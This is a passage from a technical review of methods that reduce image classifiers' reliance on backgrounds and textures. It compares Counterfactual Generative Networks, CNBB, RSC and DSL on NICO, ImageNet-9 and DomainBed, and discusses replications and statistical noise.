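|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130.2 | 0.3 | 156.1 | 0.3 |
| Shape | 85.9 | 0.2 | 100.8 | 0.3 |
| Texture | 198.4 | 0.9 | 186.5 | 0.4 |
| Background | 195.6 | 0.1 | 200.9 | 0.1 |
| Reconstruction | 38.4 | 0.3 | 19.3 | 0.4 |

Without the texture or background loss, the images look almost as realistic as BigGAN's, because one mechanism can generate nearly everything. In the original experiment, the average mask value rose to 0.9 without the texture loss, as expected if the texture network were generating most of the image. Bagad and colleagues found a value of only 0.4, which looks normal, but their generated textures still contained pieces of background. A normal average mask value therefore doesn't prove that the mechanisms have separated texture from background.

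### The three-headed classifier

The ImageNet classifier is a ResNet-50 with a shared backbone and three final layers, called heads. For a generated image of a dog with a cow's texture on a snowmobile background, the shape head is trained to predict "dog", the texture head "cow" and the background head "snowmobile". The three labels vary independently across the generated images, so texture and background don't help predict the shape label.

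Each training batch contains 256 generated images and 256 real photographs. A photograph has only one label, so training averages the three heads' scores and compares the average with that label. Sauer and Geiger started with a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it for 70 more passes through the data. They found that a smaller share of generated images gave worse results, and a larger share made training take longer without improving them.

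The classifier also averages the three heads at test time, so the background still influences its answer. For an image of a cow on snow, the shape head might give log-odds of 3 for "cow" against "dog", the texture head 1.5 and the background head −3. The average is then 0.5, or a 62% probability of "cow", while the shape head alone would give 95%. If the background head gave −6, the average would be −0.5 and the answer would be "dog". Using only the shape head would remove the background's influence, but would also lose the useful information in the texture.

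The real photographs in the batch also keep their bias. If half of the training images were the cow-and-dog photographs and half were CGN's pictures, cows would still appear in 70% of the images with grass.

### Results on coloured digits

Sauer and Geiger first tested CGN on three versions of the MNIST handwritten digits. In coloured MNIST, each digit has its own colour in the training images. Double-coloured MNIST also gives each digit its own background colour, and Wildlife MNIST replaces the colours with striped and veined textures. The test images combine digits, colours and textures at random, so only the shape indicates the right answer. Random guessing gives 10% accuracy. For these datasets, the CGN had no pretrained parts, and the classifier had a single head that predicted the shape label.

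Two of the baselines also address spurious correlations. LNTL (Learning Not to Learn) removes colour information from the features. Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), from Arjovsky and colleagues, is designed to find features whose link with the label stays the same across several training environments. Here, the correlation between colour and digit ranged from 90% to 100% across environments.

| Training | Coloured MNIST | Double-coloured MNIST | Wildlife MNIST |
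|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 35.9% | 10.3% | 10.1% |
| Plus images from an ordinary generator | 40.7% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| LNTL | 81.8% | 69.9% | 11.5% |
| IRM, two environments | 59.8% | 67.7% | 11.3% |
| IRM, five environments | Not tested | 78.9% | 76.8% |
| Original images plus CGN images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |

Every network in the table scored at least 97% on its training data. Images from an ordinary generator hardly helped because they have the same correlations as the originals. The gain therefore comes from mixing the parts rather than from having more images.

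CGN also had an advantage over IRM because Sauer and Geiger specified in advance that shape was the relevant factor, whereas with IRM this had to be learned from the environments. In a further experiment on double-coloured MNIST, they used the data to identify the relevant factor. They trained one classifier on each of the three factors and compared the accuracies in environments with different degrees of correlation.

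| Correlation in the environment | Shape classifier | Digit-colour classifier | Background-colour classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.1% | 58.7% | 82.5% |
| 95% | 85.1% | 62.7% | 88.0% |
| 100% | 85.1% | 65.1% | 90.2% |

Only the shape classifier is equally accurate in every environment, so shape is the reliable factor. Choosing the most accurate classifier would have picked background colour in the last two environments. But comparing accuracy across environments requires several environments with known differences, which an ordinary collection of photographs does not provide.

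### Results on ImageNet

To test the heads separately, Sauer and Geiger used pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that follow the shape. It was 21.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 54.8% for CGN's shape head, 16.7% for the texture head and 22.9% for the background head. The heads therefore specialised to some extent, but the shape head still followed the texture in almost half of the cases.

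Accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test fell from 76.1% to 74.0%. The 74.0% figure is for the averaged output of all three heads, so it does not show how accurate the shape head would be by itself. Training on Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the textures of photographs with those of paintings, gave a higher shape bias of 81.4% but reduced accuracy on the ordinary test to 60.2%.

The main test of backgrounds was the BG-gap on ImageNet-9, the drop in accuracy from matching to random backgrounds.

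| Training data | Original images | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | BG-gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 95.6% | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 89.2% | 73.1% | 63.7% | 9.4 |
| ImageNet and Stylized ImageNet | 94.7% | 85.9% | 78.5% | 7.4 |
| Mixed-Rand images | 73.3% | 71.5% | 71.3% | 0.2 |
| ImageNet and CGN images | 94.2% | 83.4% | 80.1% | 3.3 |

CGN reduced the gap from 7.3 points to 3.3, so the network relies less on the background. But 2.8 of these 4 points come from lower accuracy on images where the background matches the object and is helpful. Only 1.2 points come from better accuracy on random backgrounds (Mixed-Rand), which is about 49 of the 4,050 test images. The paper gives no error margins for this improvement.

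Sauer and Geiger attribute part of the remaining gap to differences between generated and real images. If these scores come from the averaged output, the background head probably also widens the gap.

### Limits of the generated images

The drop in inception score from 202.9 to 130.2 reflects visible flaws. If a bird is small and far away, the patches used for its texture include sky. A large dog may leave a faint snout in the background, though a new object usually covers such traces. The composer cannot adjust lighting or add a shadow beneath the object, so a pasted dog may seem to float. Sauer and Geiger suggest adding a small network after the composer to make the images more realistic. They acknowledge that the current images are not good enough to improve ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

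CGN also fixes the causal structure in advance. It assumes one main object in front of a separate background, which does not suit many medical scans or a street full of people. Its three factors may be the wrong ones for a particular bias. If most of the training cows are lying down, the pose is part of the shape, so a new texture or background does not change it.

The ImageNet version can produce only what BigGAN was trained to generate. ImageNet has no class called "cow", so a user would have to use "ox" instead. Anyone whose classes or settings are missing from ImageNet needs another generator, and training one requires many images and much more computing power than adapting BigGAN. Training BigGAN took up to 48 hours on 512 processor cores designed for neural networks. Sauer and Geiger report that adapting it for CGN took 12 hours on a single Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card.

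### Two replications

Two groups at the University of Amsterdam published replications of CGN in 2022, one by Bagad and colleagues and the other, *[Re] Counterfactual Generative Networks*, by Ankit, Ambekar and colleagues. Neither group matched the 12-hour training time on the same type of card. With the default settings, Ankit and colleagues estimated that training the ImageNet version would take 167 hours, and Bagad and colleagues estimated more than 200. Bagad and colleagues then found a second settings file that cut training to about 20 hours.

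On the digits, the results depended on whether the groups used the CGN that Sauer and Geiger had released or trained their own.

| CGN and classifier training data | Coloured MNIST | Double-coloured MNIST | Wildlife MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauer and Geiger, real and generated images | 95.1% | 89.0% | 85.7% |
| Bagad and colleagues, released CGN, real and generated | 95.9% | 85.5% | 62.8% |
| Bagad and colleagues, released CGN, generated only | 92.3% | 86.5% | 81.4% |
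| Ankit and colleagues, released CGN, real and generated | 97.0% | 92.3% | 88.4% |
| Ankit and colleagues, own CGN, real and generated | 69.0% | 88.5% | 72.9% |

Using the released CGN, both groups confirmed the large improvement over ordinary training. On Wildlife MNIST, however, their results with it differ by 26 points, and adding real images lowered accuracy for one group and raised it slightly for the other.

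Training a new CGN was less reliable. Bagad and colleagues found that the masks of some digits collapsed into a black disc with a white border and never recovered. The more masks collapsed, the worse the classifier became. Adding a penalty for mask pixels near the edge of the image largely solved this, and the classifiers then averaged 89.8% on coloured MNIST. The penalty suits digits because they rarely touch the edge, but it would not suit photographs in which an animal fills the frame.

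Neither group had the resources to train a classifier on all of ImageNet, so both used ImageNet-mini, which has the same 1,000 classes but only about 35,000 training images instead of more than a million. Bagad and colleagues measured a BG-gap of 4.9 points and took this as support for the original result. But their network scored only 68.3% on Mixed-Rand, about 11 points below Sauer and Geiger's ordinary ResNet-50, so the small gap may partly reflect low overall accuracy.

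Bagad and colleagues also compared their CGN classifier with a publicly released ResNet-50 on other difficult tests. The CGN classifier was less accurate, scoring 11.8% against 24.1% on sketches, 17.2% against 19.2% on stylised images, and 1.4% against 3.4% on a set of photographs chosen to be hard for classifiers. It is unclear whether the generated images caused this, because the CGN classifier also had further training on the small dataset, and they did not test a network with the same further training but without generated images. They ran most experiments only once and call their results indicative.

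When Ankit and colleagues added CGN images, their test accuracy on ImageNet-mini fell from 73.1% to 11.4% and the shape bias barely changed. On the original ImageNet-9 images, even their baseline scored 17.3%, compared with 95.6% in the CGN paper, so something other than CGN must have gone wrong in that test. The evidence that CGN helps with real photographs therefore comes mainly from Sauer and Geiger's own experiments.

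### Distillation into smaller generators

Because CGN is large, Ambekar, Tafuro and colleagues (2022) tried distillation in *SKDCGN*, which means training a small network to imitate a large one. They used the released CGN to generate 1,000 images per class from each mechanism, then trained a separate TinyGAN, a small generator, to copy each mechanism. The TinyGAN for shape replaces both a BigGAN and U2-Net.

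Ambekar and colleagues report that distilling CGN reduces its adjustable weights from 267.6 million to 19.2 million. The larger figure includes the fourth BigGAN, which CGN uses only during training. Without it, CGN uses 211.7 million weights to generate an image, about 11 times as many as the distilled version.

The small generators copied shapes and backgrounds fairly well but textures less well. More seriously, they failed when given new random numbers. CGN is useful because it can supply endless new combinations, and a copy that can only reproduce familiar images loses much of that advantage. The evidence for the small generators' quality is mostly visual, and no test measured whether a classifier trained on their images relies less on the background.

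### Confounded data

A confounder is a common cause of two features. For example, a region can determine both the breed of a cow and the landscape behind it. In *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding*, Reddy, Sharma and colleagues (2022) tested CGN on data with a correlation that its three mechanisms do not separate. They used digit datasets like those of Sauer and Geiger, with a 95% correlation between digit and colour or texture, and made the digits 0 to 4 thin and 5 to 9 thick in training. They also trained a hair colour classifier on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, and tested it on blond men, who are rare in the data.

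The CONIC method changes one attribute of an existing image and keeps another fixed. For example, it learns to turn a red 9 into a red 7, then applies the same change to a green 9 to get a green 7, which is rare in the training data. Two other networks check that the intended attribute has changed and the other has not.

| Training | Coloured digits | Double-coloured digits | Wildlife digits | CelebA, blond men |
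|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.41% | 43.31% | 28.28% | 70.64% |
| IRM | 55.25% | 49.71% | 50.26% | 72.30% |
| CGN | 42.15% | 47.50% | 43.84% | 69.25% |
| CONIC | 65.57% | 92.41% | 77.72% | 79.56% |

CGN was more accurate than ordinary training on two of the digit datasets and slightly less accurate on the other two tests, within about one standard deviation. The weak results on digits are probably mainly due to thickness, which is part of a digit's shape, so a CGN trained only on thin 3s will draw thin 3s in every colour. On CelebA, adding more CGN images made the classifier worse, and dividing a portrait into shape, texture and background does not separate hair colour from gender.

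CONIC was also faster on the digits, taking 1 to 3 minutes per attribute, against 103 to 111 minutes for CGN. But it needs labels for the attributes it changes, such as colour or gender, whereas CGN needs only class labels. Reddy and colleagues also trained CONIC's classifier with an extra loss that encourages similar outputs for images of the same class, so the improvement may not come entirely from the generated images.

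## What accuracy do the four methods reach on animals and vehicles?

There seems to be no published comparison of all four methods on NICO. One paper compares RSC with DSL, others report CNBB, and CGN appears to have no result on these images. The table below lists the main results. All the networks started from random weights, and each gain is relative to ordinary training in the same experiment.

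| Method | Part of NICO | Network | Ordinary training | With the method | Gain in points | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNBB | Animal, proportional bias | Small network | 37.2 to 43.2% | 39.1 to 44.2% | 0.7 to 1.9 | He and colleagues |
| CNBB | Vehicle, compositional bias | Small network | 40.6 to 44.0% | 41.4 to 46.0% | 0.8 to 1.9 | He and colleagues |
| CNBB | Vehicle, combined bias | Small network | 33.7 to 37.1% | 35.0 to 39.0% | 1.2 to 1.9 | He and colleagues |
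| CNBB | Animal, new contexts | ResNet-18 | 75.87% | 78.16% | 2.3 | Bai and colleagues |
| CNBB | Vehicle, new contexts | ResNet-18 | 74.52% | 77.39% | 2.9 | Bai and colleagues |
| RSC | One figure for NICO | ResNet-18 | 51.71% | 57.59% | 5.9 | Zhang and colleagues |
| DSL | One figure for NICO | ResNet-18 | 51.71% | 59.76% | 8.1 | Zhang and colleagues |

Accuracy improves in every comparison, but none of the gains has an error margin. The number of runs, three, is given only for the RSC and DSL figures.

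### CNBB on a small network

He and colleagues introduced NICO and CNBB in a 2019 paper, where they compared CNBB with the same small network under ordinary training. They also tested a version with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales features within each batch.

| Experiment | Setting | Ordinary network | With batch normalisation | CNBB | Gain of CNBB over ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
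| Random split, Animal | | 49.60% | 46.48% | 49.94% | 0.3 |
| Proportional bias, Animal | Test ratio 1:5 | 37.17% | 38.70% | 39.06% | 1.9 |
| | 1:1 | 37.80% | 39.60% | 39.60% | 1.8 |
| | 2:1 | 41.46% | 41.64% | 42.12% | 0.7 |
| | 3:1 | 42.50% | 42.00% | 43.33% | 0.8 |
| | 4:1 | 43.23% | 43.85% | 44.15% | 0.9 |
| Compositional bias, Vehicle | 3 training contexts | 40.61% | 41.98% | 41.41% | 0.8 |
| | 4 | 42.32% | 38.85% | 43.34% | 1.0 |
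| | 5 | 43.34% | 43.12% | 44.54% | 1.2 |
| | 6 | 44.03% | 44.71% | 45.96% | 1.9 |
| | 7 | 44.03% | 44.31% | 45.16% | 1.1 |
| Combined bias, Vehicle | Training ratio 1:1 | 37.07% | 33.87% | 38.98% | 1.9 |
| | 2:1 | 35.20% | 32.93% | 36.89% | 1.7 |
| | 3:1 | 34.53% | 31.20% | 35.87% | 1.3 |
| | 4:1 | 34.13% | 30.93% | 35.33% | 1.2 |
| | 5:1 | 33.73% | 30.67% | 35.02% | 1.3 |

CNBB beats the ordinary network in all 16 comparisons, by an average of 0.3 points on the random split, 1.2 under proportional bias, 1.2 under compositional bias, and 1.5 under combined bias. These averages match the gains over the ordinary network, although He et al. describe them as gains over the best baseline. Compared with the better baseline in each setting, CNBB gains only 0.4 points under proportional bias and 0.75 under compositional bias.

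They also conclude that CNBB helps more when the shift is larger. The four averages fit that claim, but most of the individual settings do not. Under proportional bias, the gain tends to be larger when the training and test ratios are further apart. Under compositional bias, the gain is smallest with three training contexts, where the shift is largest. Under combined bias, the gain falls as one context comes to dominate the training set.

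Gains this small could come from the choice of α, the parameter that limits how uneven the weights may become, because He and colleagues do not describe separate validation images for choosing it. If the nine values they tried were equally good and accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the best of the nine would still score about 1.2 points above their average. The consistent lead over the ordinary network is some evidence of a real effect, but it is weaker than 16 independent wins would be, because many of the settings share photographs.

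Other design choices affected accuracy more than CNBB's reweighting did. Under combined bias, batch normalisation lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 3.3 points, more than CNBB raised it in any setting.

Guo and colleagues list CNBB in their NICO comparison under proportional bias. They drew a new random 60% of each context for training but took CNBB's figures from the 2019 paper, so their table doesn't provide a second measurement of CNBB.

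### RSC and DSL on ResNet-18

Only Zhang and colleagues directly compare two of the four methods on NICO. For each class, they used eight contexts for training and the other two for testing. One training context was dominant, with five times as many images as each of the other seven. They trained a ResNet-18 for 60 passes through the data.

The same test includes three other methods. JiGen cuts images into tiles, shuffles them, and trains the network to predict both the arrangement and the class. M-ADA generates altered training images. DG-MMLD clusters the training images into artificial domains and tries to learn features common to all of them.

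| Training | Accuracy on NICO | Difference from ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| M-ADA | 40.78% | −10.9 |
| DG-MMLD | 47.18% | −4.5 |
| Ordinary training | 51.71% | |
| JiGen | 54.42% | +2.7 |
| RSC | 57.59% | +5.9 |
| DSL | 59.76% | +8.1 |

RSC and DSL improve on ordinary training by more than chance alone would likely explain. DSL's 2.2-point lead over RSC is less certain, because the same paper's PACS results seem to vary randomly by about that much.

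RSC's settings may also have been less suitable than DSL's. Zhang and colleagues ran RSC with its original settings, which were chosen for a pretrained network on PACS, but studied how DSL's settings affected its results on NICO. RSC might have come closer to DSL, or overtaken it, with settings chosen for a network that starts from random weights.

RSC's gain is also surprisingly large. In the same paper, with an equally uneven mix of domains, it gained only 0.5 points on PACS and 1.0 on VLCS. One difference is that the networks for PACS and VLCS were pretrained. A network trained from random weights on only a few thousand photographs is more likely to memorise them, and RSC makes memorising harder by hiding features, much as dropout does. RSC might therefore help on NICO for reasons unrelated to backgrounds.

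The results on MNIST-M, which shows digits on photographic backgrounds, fit this explanation. RSC did not help there even though the network had no pretraining, but the network already contained two dropout layers. Testing RSC on new photographs in familiar contexts would help settle the question. If it gained nearly six points there too, most of the improvement would have little to do with unfamiliar backgrounds. The same test would be useful for DSL, although its results on MNIST-M already suggest that it reduces reliance on backgrounds.

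Zhang and colleagues report one accuracy for all of NICO. They do not state whether a single network distinguished all 19 classes or the figure averages separate results for animals and vehicles. Either way, the figure doesn't show which part of the dataset accounts for the gains.

### CNBB on ResNet-18

Bai and colleagues compared their own method, DecAug, with CNBB as a baseline, using their fixed division of the contexts. DecAug uses context labels to train two branches, one to predict the class and one to predict the context. An extra loss separates the branches by making the direction that most changes the class prediction perpendicular to the one that most changes the context prediction. DecAug then distorts the context features during training so the final classifier cannot depend on them too heavily.

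*NAS-OoD* (Bai, Ye and colleagues, 2021) later added more baselines to the same table, along with a method that searches for a better network design. A generator alters the training images so that the current network misclassifies them, and the search favours the layer types that do best on the altered images. The resulting networks have 3.0 to 3.3 million weights, compared with 11.7 million for ResNet-18.

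The table shows selected results from both papers. REx, which is related to IRM, penalises differences in loss between training environments. Mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The row for random designs gives the accuracy of networks drawn at random from the designs that NAS-OoD searches.

| Method | Animal | Vehicle | Gain, Animal | Gain, Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 59.17% | 62.00% | −16.7 | −12.5 |
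| REx | 74.31% | 66.20% | −1.6 | −8.3 |
| Ordinary training | 75.87% | 74.52% | | |
| CNBB | 78.16% | 77.39% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Mixup | 80.27% | 77.00% | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| Random designs | 80.92% | 76.43% | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| JiGen | 84.95% | 79.45% | 9.1 | 4.9 |
| DecAug | 85.23% | 80.12% | 9.4 | 5.6 |
| NAS-OoD | 88.72% | 81.59% | 12.9 | 7.1 |

CNBB improves on ordinary training, but Mixup and JiGen perform about as well or better on both parts of NICO without trying to separate objects from backgrounds. Random network designs beat CNBB on animals but not on vehicles. The text of the NAS-OoD paper gives slightly lower figures for these random designs, 79.45% and 75.70%, but the conclusion is the same.

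Going by the number of images in each NICO context, the test set contains about 1,100 animals and 1,300 vehicles, so CNBB's gains amount to only about 25 more correct answers on animals and 38 on vehicles. If one method was right and the other wrong on a fifth of the photographs when comparing CNBB with ordinary training, the standard error of the gain would be 1.4 points for animals and 1.2 for vehicles, before counting variation between training runs. Neither paper gives the number of runs for these results.

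At least one other row in the original table is doubtful. The table lists DANN, a method designed to make features from different groups of images indistinguishable, at 75.59% on animals and 72.23% on vehicles, but the paper's text gives 64.77% and 58.16%. These differences are several times larger than CNBB's gain.

The NAS-OoD paper does not provide independent support for CNBB. Its figures for CNBB and ordinary training match those of Bai and colleagues to the last decimal. Bai, Ye and colleagues mark the baselines they implemented themselves, such as Mixup, and CNBB is not among them. The two published tables therefore appear to come from one experiment.

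### Does CNBB work with a ResNet?

Zhang and colleagues left CNBB out of their NICO comparison because they could not get reasonable results with it. They explain that CNBB was designed for a network similar to AlexNet, an older and simpler architecture, and that its quantisation loss, which pushes every feature towards −1 or 1, "harms ResNet significantly". They also found it hard to choose suitable settings. Unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the failure, because all three of CNBB's inventors, He, Shen and Cui, co-wrote the DSL paper.

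Bai and colleagues published their ResNet-18 results for CNBB four months earlier. They say they used code from CNBB's developers, and they trained on batches of 128 images. They do not explain how they attached CNBB to the ResNet, how they set the quantisation loss, or whether they changed it.

The formulas suggest why the settings are difficult to transfer. The image weights in CNBB add up to 1, so the classification loss is an average over the batch. For ten classes it starts at about ln 10 = 2.3. The quantisation loss, as printed, is a sum over all images and all features:

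$$\mathcal L_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\sum_i W_i\,\ell_i}_{\text{about 2.3 at the start}}\;-\;\lambda\underbrace{\sum_i\lVert g(x_i)\rVert_2^2}_{\text{up to batch size}\,\times\,\text{features}}$$

With 128 images, the second sum can reach 6,400 in the small original network, which has 50 features, and 65,536 in a ResNet-18, which has 512. A value of λ that suits the small network could therefore make the quantisation loss overwhelm the classification loss in a ResNet.

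The position of the tanh function, which limits the features to between −1 and 1, could also cause problems for CNBB. In the original network, tanh follows a layer whose output can be positive or negative. The final features of a ResNet-18 are averages of non-negative numbers, so applying tanh directly to them would give values between 0 and 1. The quantisation loss would then push every feature towards 1. Once a feature is active in every image, CNBB has no images without it to compare, and the feature no longer helps to distinguish the classes. An extra layer before the tanh would avoid this, but neither group describes that part of its implementation.

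Both reports could be accurate. With λ close to zero and α very large, the quantisation loss hardly matters and the image weights are nearly equal, so CNBB is almost the same as ordinary training. Some settings should therefore give at least the baseline accuracy on a ResNet, and a thorough search may find slightly better ones. The result of Bai and colleagues shows that their version of CNBB trained successfully, but not that the original quantisation loss suits a ResNet or that balancing the features caused the gain. Testing the same network with the extra layer and the quantisation loss but with equal image weights would isolate the effect of balancing.

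The disagreement also leaves a gap in the evidence, because neither side compared CNBB with DSL.

### CGN and the NICO classes

Sauer and Geiger built CGN for coloured digits and ImageNet, and no one seems to have adapted it to NICO since. Adapting it would require several decisions that could affect the result.

The first is how to match the classes. ImageNet has many dog breeds, so an experimenter would have to choose which ones represent NICO's "dog". None of ImageNet's 1,000 classes matches rats or helicopters. The experimenter could leave these classes without generated images, substitute similar ones such as hamsters, or train another generator on NICO, which has only about 1,300 images per class.

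NICO's contexts are also difficult for CGN because they mix places, poses and colours, which fit its three factors poorly. Changing the background would cover many of the contexts, but not a sitting monkey or an eating sheep. The CelebA portraits in the experiments of Reddy and colleagues were also a poor fit for the three factors.

It is also unclear how many generated images to add. Sauer and Geiger found that adding more always improved test accuracy on the digits, but on CelebA, accuracy fell when Reddy and colleagues used more than 1,000.

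Even if all this worked, comparing CGN with the results above would need care. The other methods learned only from NICO photographs, while CGN's generator learned from a million or more ImageNet photographs, so a classifier trained on its images would benefit indirectly from that extra data. A fair baseline would also benefit from ImageNet, for example by training on ordinary images from the same generator or by using a backbone pretrained on ImageNet.

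### Gains on animals and on vehicles

Only the experiment by Bai and colleagues allows a direct comparison of CNBB's gains on animals and vehicles. In the tests by He and colleagues, CNBB gained an average of 1.2 points on NICO's animal images and 1.2 to 1.5 points on its vehicle images, but the two parts were tested under different kinds of bias, so the difference could come from either the images or the bias.

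With ResNet-18, CNBB gained 2.3 points on animals and 2.9 on vehicles, but most methods did better on animals. Of the 13 that the NAS-OoD paper compares with ordinary training, all except CNBB and IRM gained more or lost less on animals than on vehicles.

Neither paper explains the difference, but a plausible reason is that the test contexts differ. The vehicle contexts are nearly all surroundings, such as a forest, a wharf, a velodrome or a racing track, while the animal contexts also include the colour white and the poses "standing" and "sitting". If CNBB mainly weakens the influence of backgrounds, it should help more with the vehicles. Mixup and JiGen might also help with changes in pose and colour, which would explain their larger gains on animals. A difference in room for improvement is an unlikely reason, since ordinary training gets 24.1% of the animals and 25.5% of the vehicles wrong.

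The data are too limited to confirm this. CNBB's two gains differ by 0.6 points, or about seven photographs, and the standard error of that difference is about 1.8 points under the earlier assumption about disagreements. Most animal classes also have only one test context, so a method that happened to help with white bears could raise the animal average without being better at ignoring backgrounds in general.

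*Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification* and *DecAug* give only overall accuracy for CNBB, so a large gain on one vehicle could hide losses on the others. Accuracy for each class and context would show such losses. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) reports average and worst-group accuracy for each NICO category, but it tests CLIP, a large network pretrained on images and their captions, rather than a ResNet-18 trained from random weights.

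### Why results from different papers cannot be ranked

CNBB has both the highest published accuracy, 78%, and the lowest, 35%, with RSC and DSL in between. Even on animals alone, CNBB scored 39 to 44% in its own paper's test of proportional bias and 78% in the later test.

The network and its training probably account for most of that difference. The small network reached 49.6% on a random split of the animals, where the test contexts were familiar. The ResNet-18 of Bai and colleagues reached 75.9% on contexts that were new to each class, which should be harder. The small network's images were also only 64 by 64 pixels, so a distant animal might cover just a few pixels. CNBB itself added about one point to the small network's accuracy and two to the ResNet-18's.

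Comparing gains instead of accuracies solves only part of the problem. Wang and colleagues tested several of the same methods, though none of the four, on their own harder split of the animals, where an ordinary ResNet-18 reached 42.61%. Their results show how much a gain can depend on the experiment.

| Method | Gain on animals, Bai and colleagues and Bai, Ye and colleagues | Gain on animals, Wang and colleagues | Gain on NICO, Zhang and colleagues |
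|---|---|---|---|
| JiGen | +9.1 | Not tested | +2.7 |
| Mixup | +4.4 | −1.2 | Not tested |
| REx | −1.6 | −1.5 | Not tested |
| IRM | −16.7 | −1.2 | Not tested |

Mixup goes from clearly improving accuracy to slightly reducing it, and IRM's accuracy loss shrinks from 17 points to about one. The four debiasing methods could vary just as much.

The best result on the split of Wang and colleagues came from their own method, CaaM. An ordinary attention layer multiplies each feature by a number between 0 and 1 to emphasise the useful ones. CaaM also keeps the remainder of each feature to describe the context. It uses this remainder to divide the training images into groups that differ in how the context relates to the class, then trains the emphasised part to work equally well in every group. It repeats these steps to find the groups without context labels.

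CaaM raised the ResNet-18's accuracy by 4.0 points, to 46.62%. With groups based on NICO's context labels, the ResNet-18 reached 45.77%. CaaM also raised a small transformer's accuracy from 35.62% to 37.61%. Wang and colleagues report that CaaM improved on a network with ordinary attention by 13.37% on rare contexts and 9.64% on frequent ones. These are presumably relative increases, because CaaM's overall accuracy of 46.62% is 4.2 points, or 9.8% in relative terms, above that network's 42.46%.

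On ImageNet-9, where the location of each object is known, the share of the network's attention inside the object's rectangle rose from 69.7% with ordinary attention to 78.4% with CaaM. This is stronger evidence than a few example pictures, such as the activation maps in *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022). Those maps show an ordinary ResNet-18 responding to the background of NICO photographs and another method, PrimeNet, responding to the object. A similar measurement for RSC, CNBB and DSL on NICO would help to show whether their gains come from relying less on the background.

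JiGen was tested alongside CNBB in one experiment and alongside RSC and DSL in another, but it isn't a reliable link between the two because its gain over ordinary training was 9.1 points in one and 2.7 in the other. On animals, CNBB is 6.8 points below JiGen and DSL is 5.3 points above it. Adding these gaps to put DSL about 12 points ahead of CNBB would assume that JiGen is equally effective in both experiments.

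## Do the gains survive retesting under equal conditions?

The gains reported so far mostly come from experiments in which each group chose its own baseline, settings and test images. Later studies reran RSC, and one reran DSL, with the same network and rules for every method. RSC's advantage over ordinary training usually shrinks to about a point or disappears, with one clear exception. DSL keeps a gain of one to three points in three of its four tests, but its inventors ran all four. None of these studies includes CNBB or CGN.

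### How a gain can arise without better debiasing

A new method can beat ordinary training simply because its inventors spent more time tuning it. They may try dozens of settings for their own method and take the baseline from an older paper, as Huang and colleagues did for RSC. The new method may also start from a better pretrained backbone or use stronger augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops, rotations and colour shifts).

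Chance can have the same effect. Suppose a new method is exactly as good as ordinary training, and both average 80% over many runs. The starting weights and the order of the images are random, so accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of, say, 1 point. Five runs of the new method might score 79.1%, 80.4%, 80.0%, 79.3% and 81.2%. Their average is 80.0%, but a paper that reported only the best run would show a gain of 1.2 points. The expected size of this false gain grows with the number of runs:

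| Runs to choose from | Expected lead of the best run over the true average |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 1.9 points |

The same thing happens when researchers compare 20 settings, or 20 checkpoints from one run, and keep whichever does best on the test images.

Reporting the average of all runs removes this advantage but not the noise. If each method has *n* runs with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the difference between their averages is:

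$$\mathrm{SE}=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point and each method is run three times, the difference between two methods' mean accuracies has a standard error of 0.8 points, so a one-point gain could easily be due to chance. Eight runs each would reduce the standard error to 0.5 points. A standard deviation of 1 point is realistic for PACS, where Zhang and colleagues, in their NICO++ paper, measured 0.8 points for both ordinary training and RSC and 1.25 for DSL.

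### RSC in DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test program for domain generalisation. Every method uses the same pretrained ResNet-50, augmentation and data splits. For each method and test domain, DomainBed runs three searches, each training 20 networks with different random combinations of settings, for a total of 60 networks. It selects the best network from each search using held-out images from the training domains, not test images.

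*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reprints DomainBed's results for ordinary training and RSC. The last column of the table gives the gain reported in the original RSC paper, which used smaller networks for VLCS and Office-Home. DomainNet contains nearly 600,000 images in six styles.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | RSC | Difference | Gain in the RSC paper |
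|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5% ± 0.2 | 85.2% ± 0.9 | −0.3 | +4.5 |
| VLCS | 77.5% ± 0.4 | 77.1% ± 0.5 | −0.4 | +2.7 |
| Office-Home | 66.5% ± 0.3 | 65.5% ± 0.9 | −1.0 | +2.6 |
| DomainNet | 40.9% ± 0.1 | 38.9% ± 0.5 | −2.0 | Not tested |

Only the difference on DomainNet is clearly larger than the error margins, so these results do not show that RSC is generally harmful. However, its gains on the other three datasets depended on the original conditions.

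Huang and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 on PACS, which allows a closer comparison. Accuracy with ordinary training rose from 83.3% in their paper to 85.5% in DomainBed, while accuracy with RSC fell from 87.8% to 85.2%. The stronger baseline accounts for a little under half of the change in the gap between them. The rest comes from RSC's lower score, which is unsurprising because Huang and colleagues chose its settings using accuracy on the PACS test domains.

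### Information from pretraining

DomainBed starts with networks pretrained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Yu and colleagues argue that this can leak information about the test, because the test photographs may resemble ImageNet's. To measure how much ImageNet pretraining contributes to performance, they compared training the whole network with training only the final layer, which leaves the pretrained backbone unchanged. They repeated the comparison with MoCo-v2, which pretrains on images without labels.

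| Pretraining of the ResNet-50 | Office-Home, final layer only | Office-Home, whole network | NICO++, final layer only | NICO++, whole network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 67.9% | 65.5% | 74.1% | 76.1% |
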